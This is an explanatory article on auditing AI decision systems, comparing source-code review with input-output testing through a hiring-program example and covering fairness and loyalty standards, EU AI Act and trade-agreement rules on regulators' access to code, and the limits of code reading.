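# Code Review and Input-Output Testing in Audits of AI Systems

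## What an auditor can examine, and what fairness, loyalty and transparency mean

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system meets a stated requirement, such as a legal ban on discrimination or a promise to its users. The auditor may be a regulator, a court's expert, a hired firm, a researcher or a journalist. The operator is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. Some audited systems follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others are learned models, whose decision rules come from past data.

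An auditor can read a system's code, inspect its trained model, or feed it inputs and study the outputs. People disagree about how far input-output testing can replace reading the code. In 2018 a French government mission led by the member of parliament Cédric Villani published AI for Humanity, a report on AI strategy. Its ethics chapter, *What are the Ethics of AI?*, argued that auditors can often test a program with invented data instead of examining its code. Whether that is right depends on the kind of system and what the auditor is trying to establish.

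### A hiring system and its parts

Suppose a staffing agency uses a program to decide which applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs to invite for interview. The program reduces each CV to the applicant's years of relevant experience, whether they have a forklift licence, their longest career break and their postcode. It then computes a score and invites the applicant if the score reaches the pass mark.

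In the rule-based version, a programmer has written the scoring rules by hand. An applicant gets 10 points per year of experience, up to 50, gets 20 more for the licence, and loses 15 for a career break longer than twelve months. The postcode does not affect the score. The pass mark is 50. Someone with four years' experience and a licence scores 60 and gets an interview. A fourteen-month career break would reduce that person's score to 45, which is below the pass mark.

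The scoring rules are in the source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write to create a program. The pass mark is in the configuration, a separate file of settings that the agency can change without changing the code. The CV is the input, and the invitation or rejection is the output.

In the learned version, training replaces the hand-written points. The agency's programmers take 20,000 old applications, each labelled with a recruiter's decision, and run a training program that adjusts the numbers inside a small neural network, called weights, until its scores match those decisions as closely as possible. When the network processes a CV, it computes intermediate values called activations, which differ from CV to CV while the weights stay the same. The training artefacts are the weights file and the data, labels, settings and logs that go into or come out of training.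 This version still has source code, but most of it is for training and running the network.

Both versions may penalize career breaks, but the penalty is visible only in the first, where it is a line of code. If recruiters used to mark people down for breaks, the second version's weights will probably reproduce the habit without any line of code that states it. AI for Humanity draws the same contrast in general terms, describing hand-written rules as explainable by definition because a programmer fixed them in advance and one can tell which of them fired in a given case.

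### Code review, input-output testing and the two meanings of "white-box"

Code review, also called static analysis, means reading source code without running it. Input-output testing, which many writers call black-box testing, means judging a system only from inputs and the outputs they produce. A system may be a black box because the agency refuses to show its code, which makes even the simple points system opaque to an outsider. The mechanism may also be too complicated to follow, as in a neural network, which is opaque even to the people who built it.

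Model-internal access, meaning access to weights and activations, is separate from both code review and input-output testing. The term "white-box" can blur this distinction, because in ordinary software testing it means that the tester reads the code and uses it to design the tests. For example, a tester who has seen the twelve-month rule will submit one CV with a break of exactly twelve months and another with a break of thirteen. Without seeing the rule, a tester might try a thousand CVs and still not test both sides of the cutoff.

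Recent work on AI audits uses "white-box" differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how much a result shifts when a weight or input changes slightly) and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further. The paper puts source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results under "outside-the-box" access instead, meaning access to information about how the system was developed and deployed.

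| Part of the hiring system | Category in Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|
| CVs submitted, invitations and rejections returned | Black-box |
| A few internal values, such as some activations | Grey-box |
| All weights, activations and gradients; further training | White-box |
| Source code, training settings, old applications, deployment details | Outside-the-box |

Grey-box access covers everything between querying alone and full access. For a language model, it might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. One form very close to full access is called "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

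White-box access includes black-box access, but outside-the-box access is separate from both. An auditor who holds only the agency's code and old applications cannot query the live system, and an auditor who has every weight may never have seen the training data. Casper and colleagues argue that close scrutiny requires both white-box and outside-the-box access. Readers of an audit report therefore cannot tell from the phrase "we had white-box access" whether the auditors read the code.

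### Fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. French law lists 25 of them, according to *Algorithms* (2020), a report by the French think tank Institut Montaigne. Leaving the attribute out of the inputs does not rule out discrimination, because other inputs, called proxies, may be correlated with it. *Algorithms* gives the example of shopping data, from which a customer's sex is easy to guess.

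Unequal treatment occurs when a system gives different answers to two people who differ only in a protected attribute. An auditor can check for it directly with a paired test, submitting two CVs that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex and comparing the results. This test will find no unequal treatment in the points system above, because none of the scoring rules uses sex.

Unequal outcomes are another matter. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 320 of each would reach 50 points before any deduction for career breaks. More of the women have taken long breaks. The deduction pushes 20 of the men and 110 of the women below the pass mark, so the agency invites 300 men and 210 women. The fairness gap, which researchers also call the demographic parity gap, is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable outputs:

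fairness gap = (men invited ÷ men who applied) − (women invited ÷ women who applied)

= 300/1,000 − 210/1,000 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

The selection ratio uses the same two rates but divides the lower by the higher, which gives 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. A woman's chance of an interview is therefore 70% of a man's. The two measures can give very different impressions. Rates of 90% and 81% also produce a gap of nine points, but their ratio is 0.90. Rates of 2% and 1% produce a gap of only one point, but their ratio is 0.50. If an audit report gives only one measure and omits the underlying rates, readers can't work out the other.

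Neither figure proves illegality. According to the French text of the Villani report, published by Vie publique, an apparently neutral criterion that puts some people at a particular disadvantage can legally count as discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. The measured gap raises the question of whether the agency could defend its break rule on those grounds, but doesn't settle it.

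Institut Montaigne defines individual fairness as treating people with similar profiles alike, and group fairness as not arbitrarily disadvantaging a group. It holds that the two are mathematically incompatible. In the hiring example, if the agency keeps the break rule and lowers the pass mark for women until the rates match, a man and a woman with identical CVs can get different answers. If it drops the break rule, it invites 320 men and 320 women and treats identical CVs identically. The two kinds of fairness conflict when an operator insists on a criterion on which the groups differ, which it sometimes has good reason to do.

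The fairness gap also doesn't measure whether the people selected could do the job. Institut Montaigne describes an alternative for university admissions, which requires the share of false positives (admitted students who turn out to lack the required level) to be the same for men and women. This is arguably closer to what people mean by a fair decision, but to check it, the auditor needs to know how the admitted students fared, whereas the fairness gap can be calculated from each person's group and result alone.

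The gender balance to aim for is also a choice. Institut Montaigne reports on a large temping company that counts how many men's and women's CVs its algorithm recommends for each profession. If it found an imbalance, the company could adjust towards the balance it has seen historically in that job, the balance in the profession across a region or country, or a figure that management picks. The first option would leave a long-standing imbalance unchanged.

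### Loyalty

"Loyalty", an odd word to apply to software in English, comes from the French *loyauté*, which in law carries a sense of good faith and honest dealing. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to its government, brought the term into the debate on algorithms with its 2014 study *Le numérique et les droits fondamentaux*, which dealt with platforms such as search engines and marketplaces. The Conseil reasoned that nobody can require a search engine to be neutral, because its whole purpose is to rank sites, but that its operator can owe users *loyauté*. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, quotes the study's definition of this duty as providing the ranking service in good faith, without distorting it or diverting it to ends other than the users' interest.

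The platform must therefore use ranking criteria that are relevant to serving the user, and tell users what those criteria are. The CNIL stresses that the principle limits which criteria the operator may choose, as well as requiring the algorithm to do what the operator says it does. It wanted to extend the principle beyond platforms to all algorithms, and gave the example of a medical decision aid that puts too much weight on keeping hospital beds full.

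English translations have made the idea of loyalty less clear. Conseil d'État's *Fundamental rights in the digital age*, the English summary of the 2014 study, describes the duty as one to treat users "fairly". CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* uses "loyalty" in a heading and "fairness" in the text beneath it for the same principle. French writers on audits don't always define the word either. A 2022 article by Benoit Rottembourg, of the French computer science institute Inria, has "disloyalty detection" in its title but discusses biases and unfair behaviour without defining loyalty.

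Yet a system can meet either standard, loyalty or fairness, without meeting the other. For example, the agency might tell applicants that it ranks them on experience and qualifications, while its code secretly adds 20 points for anyone who trained at a school the agency owns. If equal numbers of men and women went there, the bonus may leave the fairness gap at zero, but it is still disloyal. According to a lawyers' article in Edition Multimédia (2014), a duty of loyalty would forbid platforms to hide this sort of aim or conflict of interest. Conversely, if the agency openly announces the career-break rule, the rule may be loyal and still keep some women from getting interviews.

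Institut Montaigne's report defines loyalty in two ways. In a footnote, an algorithm is loyal when it meets the requirements its designer set. A few pages later, it is loyal when it respects the expectations of its users, which the report says are different from the designer's. Under the first definition, the hidden school bonus is loyal because the agency wanted it, so that definition cannot be a useful standard for an audit. The second leaves unclear who counts as a user, since the agency's paying customers are employers but applicants have the most at stake.

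The definition of loyalty an auditor can use is narrower than the Conseil d'État's principle. A system is loyal if it does what its operator says it does, and does nothing undisclosed against the interests of the people who use it or whom it judges. The auditor can then compare the operator's public statement with the system's behaviour. A disclosed school bonus passes this test, although it would probably fail the Conseil d'État's.

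### Transparency

Transparency means giving the people affected, or an overseer, true and usable information about how the operator reaches its decisions. The CNIL reports a widespread view that publishing source code alone would not help most of the public understand the system. Many specialists it consulted would rather ask for intelligibility, meaning an explanation in words of the system's general logic. The sociologist Dominique Cardon told the CNIL's public debate that people need to understand what goes into an algorithm, what comes out, and what it is for. There are also reasons to keep code private. It may be a trade secret, and Google fears that sites would manipulate their search rankings if they knew the details.

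A rejected applicant to the staffing agency can act on or contest an explanation such as "You scored 45, the pass mark is 50, and your fourteen-month career break lowered your score by 15 points." Several thousand lines of code would be of little use to the applicant, but an auditor may well want them to check whether the explanation is true.

### The Villani claim

AI for Humanity says it is "not always necessary, useful or even possible" to draw conclusions from examining source code. Auditors may instead just submit false input data or create large numbers of user profiles to precise specifications. To check a recruitment website for sex discrimination, they would submit very many CVs from men and women with the same career paths, representative of the job seekers the site targets, and compare the interviews and average salaries offered to each group. The law could require the provider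 to open a dedicated API, an interface through which other programs can query the system, so that auditors could run these tests with large numbers of artificial users.

"Not always" is a modest claim and hard to deny, but the proposed test has problems. CVs with the same career paths include the same career breaks, so they work well for detecting unequal treatment. If the auditor sent them to the staffing agency, men and women would be invited at identical rates, and the nine-point gap among real applicants would not appear. To find that gap, the auditor needs CVs that differ between men and women as real ones do. The mission called for one set of CVs with both properties, which is impossible where men's and women's careers differ.

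The proposal also asks for more than the English version suggests. The English version has auditors check the "fairness and equity" of a program, while the French text at Vie publique has *équité* and *loyauté*, and explains *loyauté* as doing exclusively what the program is supposed to do. That is hard to establish by testing, because a test will reveal the hidden school bonus only if some of the invented CVs happen to name the school.

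The mission did not think testing was enough for every purpose. It wanted a body of certified experts whose audits would carry weight as evidence in disputes, and it warned that observing an algorithm's behaviour and effects from outside will, in a great many cases, not be enough to establish "admissible facts". Investigators may then have to examine documents. The French text adds that a company under investigation might hand over a different version of its system from the one it uses in the field, a caution missing from the English page.

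## Choosing the evidence and obtaining access

Whether an auditor needs the code depends on the claim. Someone who calls the staffing agency's hiring program biased may mean that it invites fewer women, that it uses applicants' sex, or that it learned to copy recruiters who marked women down. An auditor would need different evidence to check each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that can settle it | In the hiring example |
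|---|---|---|
| One group gets fewer favourable decisions | Decisions, with each person's group | Invitations and rejections for men and for women |
| The system uses a protected attribute | Code, the list of model inputs, or paired tests | Whether the program reads the applicant's sex, or its answer changes when only the sex does |
| The system departs from its published rule | Code, or past decisions compared with the rule | Scores recalculated from the published points |
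| One person got a decision for a particular reason | Records of the decision, the input, and the model or rules then in use | The CV as the program read it, the score and that day's pass mark |
| A bias has a particular cause | Training artefacts | The 20,000 old applications and the recruiters' labels |

An auditor can measure unequal outcomes without any code. The usual difficulty is knowing who belongs to which group. The agency may never have asked applicants for their ethnicity, and EU data protection law allows organisations to process such data only under narrow exceptions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened one of these exceptions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, had allowed only the providers (developers) of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Organisations that use those systems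 can now do so too, as can providers and users of other AI systems, if it is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards.

Code can support a stronger conclusion than tests about whether a system uses a protected attribute. If an auditor reads the points system's code and finds no rule that uses sex, that finding applies to every possible applicant, while paired tests cover only the pairs tested. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot guarantee, without further assumptions, that there are none. In the learned version, the code shows which fields go into the network, and if sex is one of them, paired tests can show whether it changes the answers.

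Comparing decisions with a published rule can show that a system departs from the rule without showing why. Suppose the agency publishes its points table, and an applicant with three years' experience, no licence and no career break gets an interview. The published rule gives the applicant 30 points, 20 short of the pass mark. The auditor now knows that the system uses an undisclosed factor, and the code would show that this is the bonus for attending the agency's own school. But if nobody from that school applied during the period the auditor checks, every decision will match the published rule.

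To explain a single decision, an auditor needs records that the agency may not have kept. If the agency raised the pass mark from 45 to 50 in May, someone with 45 points would get an interview in April but a rejection in June. An auditor who had only the current configuration could not explain the April invitation. For this reason, Kushe (2026) argues in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* that regulators need logs and input-output records as well as code. The code contains the rules and weightings the developer chose, but regulators need the records to see how the system behaved in practice.

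To find the cause of a bias in the learned version, the auditor would check whether recruiters had rejected applicants with career breaks more often than similar applicants without them. Knowing how the developer gathered the data can also help. Casper and colleagues note that if the people who supplied the training judgments were unrepresentative, the system may have absorbed their biases.

### What the AI Act lets regulators see

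A hired auditor gets whatever access the contract provides, while a journalist may have only the access the public has. Casper and colleagues argue that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it, because an audit can reveal weaknesses that damage their reputation or expose them to liability.

Regulators can compel access. The AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that filter job applications, and national market surveillance authorities check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 74*, an online copy of the provision, sets out what these authorities can demand. Paragraph 12 entitles them to full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. Paragraph 13 deals with source code and is much stricter. The authority must make a reasoned request,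 and both of these conditions must hold:

- Access to the code is "necessary to assess the conformity" of the system with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- "Testing or auditing procedures and verifications based on the data and documentation" from the provider "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The Act therefore puts testing, data and documents ahead of code. Neither paragraph mentions a model's weights. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), a set of proposals from a technology trade association, interprets "source code" as human-readable instructions only, excluding weights, training data and logs. On that reading, an authority could use paragraph 13 to see how the agency trained its network, but would need another legal basis to examine the trained network.

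The hand-written points system may not fall under the Act. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and a fixed table of points arguably does not infer anything. Some rule-based software does count, since the Digital Omnibus lists expert systems among the technologies that the Act's assessment bodies may handle. But for the simplest programs, where the code contains the whole decision rule, the Act may not give an authority the right to read that code.

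Other people have weaker rights. A public body that enforces anti-discrimination law can ask the market surveillance authority for information and documents, and the authority must request them from the system's provider or user if necessary. Article 86 of the Act, as it appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output, such as rejected applicants, obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not entitle them to the code. National law may offer more where the operator is a public body. In the BOSCO case, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give a civic group access to a program's source code.

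### When the AI Act's powers take effect

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical force yet for high-risk systems. The requirements for those systems were due to start on the same day, but according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus postponed them and only the remaining provisions start on that date.

The Omnibus left Article 74 unchanged but moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. The requirements start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An authority can demand code only to check conformity with these requirements, so it probably could not justify a request to the staffing agency before December 2027.

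Even then, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the requirements start only if its design later changes significantly. If the agency has used its network since 2026, it could argue that retraining on newer applications doesn't change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

In June 2025, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked for the deletion of the power to access source code. *AI Act simplification* (2025), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, also listed "unjustified access to source code" among the provisions to remove. The European Union granted a delay but kept the power.

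### Online platforms and general-purpose models

Regulators have broader access to the algorithms of the largest online services. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including LinkedIn. Article 40 allows the Commission, or the national regulator where the company is based, to demand the data needed to check compliance and an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of the company's algorithms. Article 69 lets the Commission demand access to algorithms and explanations of them during an inspection, and Article 72 lets it order such access as part of its monitoring.

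None of these three articles requires the Commission to exhaust testing first. The articles have applied to the first group of large services since August 2023, and the Digital Omnibus on AI does not amend them. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. The detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if providing the data would seriously endanger trade secrets or security.

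The Omnibus added another way to get access to these platforms. It put the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, in charge of AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider built the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, it has the same powers as market surveillance authorities to obtain data, documents and source code. It can ask for information informally or require it through a binding decision, which it can enforce with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

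The AI Office may also order companies to explain and give access to their systems, preserve data and documents, and admit outside auditors. The provision on these orders does not repeat the two conditions on source code, but a company would probably insist on them if the AI Office asked for the code itself.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can then request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", without having to exhaust testing first. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that draft procedural rules from March 2026 would extend inspection to model weights and hosting infrastructure. The software industry group BSA responded that the Act's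 wording is deliberately open-ended but ties access to the specific purpose of evaluating the model.

### Trade agreements

A government's trade commitments can limit what its regulators may demand. In many digital trade agreements, governments promise not to require "the transfer of, or access to, source code", according to the Blavatnik School of Government's brief *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024). The school warns against locking in these clauses before anyone knows how much disclosure effective audits of complex AI systems will need, and recommends revising or removing them.

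These commitments influenced the AI Act before it became law. The University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021) reported on research by Kristina Irion, a law professor there. She concluded that the EU's position on source code in trade talks limited its ability to regulate AI in consumers' interests.

Irion later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request, according to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, reports that the Commission's trade department asked colleagues drafting the Act to remove a reference to "full" access to source code. It also asked them to allow access only to assess whether a high-risk system conformed to the Act, and to bind anyone who received code to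 confidentiality. The Commission's published draft contained all these changes. The necessity condition in today's Article 74 therefore comes at least partly from trade policy.

How much a trade agreement restricts audits depends on its exceptions. Article 9.9 of the EU-India free trade agreement, whose text the parties released in February 2026, bars governments from demanding source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. Kushe describes two exceptions. Authorities may seek code for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement actions or court proceedings, if they pursue a legitimate policy objective and keep the code confidential. They may also obtain targeted access to remedy a breach of competition law or barriers to entry in digital markets.

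Kushe objects that both exceptions apply only once a case is under way, so India could not routinely audit a lending or medical system before its release. The words "inspections" and "examinations" may allow more than that, but the agreement does not explicitly provide for routine audits. The India-UK agreement is more permissive. According to Kushe, one footnote clarifies that protection for an algorithm in source code does not cover descriptions of it elsewhere, such as in documentation. Another mentions "algorithmic accountability" and lets authorities require companies to preserve code and make it available for investigations.

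Kushe contrasts India's position with that of the EU, which has Article 74. The contrast is weaker than it looks for code, because European authorities also have to justify each request and try other methods first. Their advantage is mainly the right to data and documentation under paragraph 12.

The EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement took effect on 1 February 2026 (European Commission, *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force*, 2026). It bans forced transfers of source code, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi (2025) acknowledged that such agreements contain important exceptions, but argued that these exceptions have well-documented limits and that the Singapore and Korea agreements could weaken enforcement of EU digital law.

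DIGITALEUROPE, by contrast, uses these clauses to argue that the AI Act's powers to access source code conflict with the EU-Japan trade agreement and should be removed. Its proposals do not discuss whether the agreement's exceptions would cover a regulator's request, so they do not establish a conflict.

### Should testing come before code?

In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that "there will always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. In the *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), published by the Polish employers' organisation ZPP, business groups also argued that the draft Act's power to access source code was disproportionate, and they wanted trade secrets law to protect code.

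Auditors have good reason to start with input-output tests. These measure how a system affects people, which is often what the audit needs to find out, and they reveal little of the operator's confidential information. They also suit learned models, whose code mostly covers how they are trained and run. If a regulator wants to know whether an agency invites fewer women than men, reading the code first would waste time. Google's *Recommendations for regulating AI* says that audits before release should focus on processes, meaning how a company builds and checks its systems.

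But "always" is too strong, even if "performance" only means accuracy. A claim about accuracy is different from a claim that the system contains no undisclosed rule. Tests can easily miss the school bonus, for example, which someone reading the code could find on one line.

Code can also improve the tests. According to Casper and colleagues, information about how a developer built a system helps auditors design tests, notice warning signs and trace problems to their source. An authority that must exhaust testing before it sees the code has to design its tests without this help. But Casper and colleagues' specific argument for source code is fairly modest, mainly that auditors save time if they can reuse the developer's code and settings for technical evaluations instead of rebuilding them. They provide much more evidence for access to weights and training data.

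How hard this condition is to meet depends on what authorities and courts will accept as proof that testing is "insufficient". If an authority has to show that its tests missed something, it may need to know about the hidden rule before it can ask for the code that contains it. The condition is much easier to meet if the authority only has to show that tests could not settle the question. For example, if the documentation lists the applicant's school as an input but the public description of the scoring omits it, the authority could argue that there are too many schools to test and that it needs to read the relevant code. This would work only if the documentation is accurate, and a company that hides a bonus from applicants may also omit it from the documentation.

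### Secrecy objections and secure inspection

Companies' most common objection is that access could expose trade secrets. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, argues that authorities lack the technical means to protect source code and that anyone who gained improper access could sell its vulnerabilities or pass the code to competitors. Code could also leak through legal proceedings. CCIA Europe, another technology trade association, complained in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation* (2026) that the draft procedures for general-purpose models gave third parties overly broad access to case files, which may include source code. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the Digital Omnibus provides for negotiated disclosure of the file, with protection for business secrets.

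Privacy matters more for records and training data than for code. The agency's 20,000 old applications contain names, work histories and perhaps mentions of illnesses that explain career breaks. An auditor who only wants to calculate a fairness gap doesn't need complete CVs. Tracing a bias to recruiters' labels requires more detail, but the auditor could examine the applications on the agency's computers and take away only totals.

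Operators also worry that people will game rules they know about. If the agency published its points table, some applicants might disguise a fourteen-month career break. Others might get a forklift licence, which is no problem if the licence helps them do the job. The risk is greatest when a rule uses something that is easy to fake or has little to do with ability. This risk is a reason to be careful about publishing the rule, but a weak reason to refuse a confidential audit.

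Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know an audit's tests can change a system's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors therefore have a reason for secrecy too, and may want to withhold their test CVs from the agency until they have finished.

Secure inspection addresses many of these objections by letting auditors examine material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe one arrangement in which auditors develop their analysis with complete access to a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs that analysis on the real system. This can still leak information, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling a developer's objections to particular requests, and acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to make such interfaces both flexible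 and secure.

Auditors can also work on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already follow, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could bring the risk of a leak close to that from the company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

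On-site inspection would largely address DIGITALEUROPE's concern about authorities storing code badly, because they would not need to store it. But it costs more than sending files, and a small regulator may not have enough people who can read the code. Auditors also depend on the company to show them the right material.

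## Reading the source code

An auditor who has obtained access to the code first needs to work out what there is to read. Operators seldom keep a whole decision rule in one file. For the points system that screens warehouse supervisors, the auditor would ask for:

- the repository, which is the folder of source code together with the history of every change, so that the auditor can see when a rule appeared and who added it
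- the dependencies, meaning other people's software that the program needs in order to run, with exact version numbers (the agency might use an outside package to read dates from CVs)
- the configuration, which contains the pass mark
- the outside data sources, such as an official register that the program consults to confirm forklift licences.

Comparing this list with the code can expose gaps. If the program calls a function named "adjust_score" and nothing in the repository or the dependencies defines it, the agency has not handed over the whole decision rule.

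### Tracing inputs and testing branches

The auditor then follows each input from the point where the program reads it to the decision. For career breaks, the program takes the dates of each job from the CV, calculates the gaps between jobs, keeps the longest and checks it against the twelve-month limit. The auditor can also work backwards from the line that issues the invitation, listing everything that can change the score. This can turn up an input that nobody had mentioned, such as the applicant's school.

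Finding a protected attribute in the code does not prove that it affects the decision. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, gives the example of a hiring system that may read applicants' gender, but only to keep statistics. The auditor has to check that gender is not used to calculate the score. An auditor can also easily miss an attribute that the program uses indirectly. A search for the word "sex" will find nothing if the program uses the applicant's title, Mr or Mrs.

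While reading the code, the auditor notes every branch, a place where the program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. The table shows some branches that an auditor might find in the hiring program. Only the first is among the rules that the agency admits to.

| Kind of branch | Example | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Subtract 15 points if the break is longer than 12 months | Whether a break of exactly 12 months counts under the agency's stated rule |
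| Special case | Add 20 points if the school is on a list | Whether the agency has told applicants |
| Missing data | If the CV gives no dates, set the break to 99 months | Whether applicants who left out dates lose points for a break they never took |
| Protected attribute | Choose a different pass mark if the title is "Mrs" | Whether the law allows any such difference |

The auditor can then write a test for each branch. Kroll and colleagues explain that reading the code makes testing more efficient because, if the code shows that a program treats a class of inputs identically, the auditor can test one input from the class and infer the results for the rest. In the points system, experience stops adding to the score after five years, so if the program counts whole years there are only six classes of experience: zero, one, two, three, four, and five or more. There are two classes for the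 licence (held or not) and two for breaks (longer than twelve months or not). This gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, so 24 CVs cover everything the scoring rules can do. The auditor would choose values right at the cutoffs.

An auditor without the code could submit the same 24 CVs but would not know that they were enough, because for all the auditor knew, the score might also depend on the postcode, the school, the font or the day of the week.

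The tests also check the auditor's reading of the code. If a CV that should score 45 scores 60, the auditor may have misread a line or missed a setting, or the agency may be running different code from what it handed over.

### A wrong rule that affects 1 applicant in 2,000

Suppose a government pays a heating subsidy to households with a yearly income of no more than €12,000, plus €3,000 for each child. A program asks the tax agency for the household's income and decides as follows:

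```
income = tax_agency_record(applicant)
if income is missing:
    income = 999999
limit = 12000 + 3000 * children
if income <= limit:
    approve
else:
    reject
```

For 1 applicant in 2,000, the tax agency has no record, perhaps because the person earned too little to file a return. The programmer filled the blank with an absurdly high number, maybe as a temporary marker, and the program rejects everyone assigned that number. If all of these people are in fact poor enough to qualify, the program would wrongly refuse 500 out of a million applicants.

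Someone reading the code can see the branch on the second and third lines, and can see that the law contains no such rule. Now suppose that another auditor has no code, draws 500 applicants at random and checks each decision against the law. The chance that any one of them escapes the faulty rule is 1,999 in 2,000, or 0.9995. The chance that all 500 escape it is

0.9995^500 ≈ 0.78.

The test therefore has a 78% chance of missing the error. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditor would need to sample about 6,000 applicants (0.9995^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9995). Even a sample that includes an affected applicant may not reveal the error. The tax record, where an auditor would usually check income, is empty, so the refusal looks like any other until somebody finds out what the household earned in some other way.

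Random sampling is a rather weak form of testing, though. A competent tester who couldn't see the code would still try blank fields, zeros and negative numbers, because programs often mishandle them, and a single applicant with no tax record would expose this rule. The advantage of reading the code is much bigger for conditions like the one behind the school bonus.

The comparison also leaves out the reader's error rate. Few people would overlook a strange number in eight lines of code, but the chance of overlooking it in 200,000 lines is much higher and has no simple formula.

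### What readers miss

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption program OpenSSL, is the standard example of an error that readers of source code overlooked. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, and a large share of the world's websites relied on OpenSSL. Anyone could read the program's code, and the faulty lines had passed the project's own review. Yet Kroll and colleagues recount that nobody noticed the flaw for two years, even though it came from a common programming mistake. The best commercial tools of the time for finding this kind of mistake also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were built to recognise.

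Heartbleed is good evidence that publishing code does not ensure that anyone checks it properly. It is weaker evidence that an auditor reading the rules of a benefits program would miss a mistake. Heartbleed was caused by a check that the OpenSSL programmers had left out, and missing code is hard to notice. A wrong eligibility rule is often written in the code, where the auditor can compare it with a law or a published table.

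Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write a program that performs a simple task but secretly does something malicious as well, such as miscounting votes. They try to write it so that other programmers who inspect the source code find nothing wrong. Outside contests, unauthorised code sat for years in NetScreen, a line of Juniper network security devices, despite a good deal of expert review. An agency could therefore try to disguise its school bonus as something dull, such as a correction to the way the program reads dates. But an auditor who traced the inputs should be suspicious of a date correction that depends on the applicant's school.

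Code review alone misses errors that come from how a program interacts with its environment, which includes the computer's other software, its files, its hardware, and the date and time. For example, suppose the hiring program measures a current career break up to today's date. The same CV could then pass on 30 April and fail on 2 May, and an auditor who tried to reproduce an old decision would get the wrong answer unless the agency had recorded the date.

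Dependencies cause similar trouble. According to Kroll and colleagues, a line of code can have radically different meanings depending on the version of one dependency, and in some languages, such as PHP, the settings can change what a statement means. An update to the package that reads dates might make it read "03/04/2024" as 4 March instead of 3 April, which could lengthen or shorten somebody's career break even if the agency's own code stayed the same. Configuration can matter as much as code. Kroll and colleagues cite an Airbus A400M military transport plane that crashed because of a software configuration error.

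For these reasons, Kroll and colleagues say that code review must cover a large part of a system and include some information about how the program runs. An auditor would want to run the tests on a copy of the real set-up, with the same versions and settings, and record the date and any random starting values.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly determine from source code, for every program, whether it discriminates. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953: no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property.

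"Behaviour" here means which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and a property is "nontrivial" if some programs have it and others don't. Giving different answers to some man and some woman with identical CVs is a property of a program's behaviour, so the theorem applies. It doesn't apply to whether a program contains the word "sex", because that is a property of the program's text and can be checked in any text editor.

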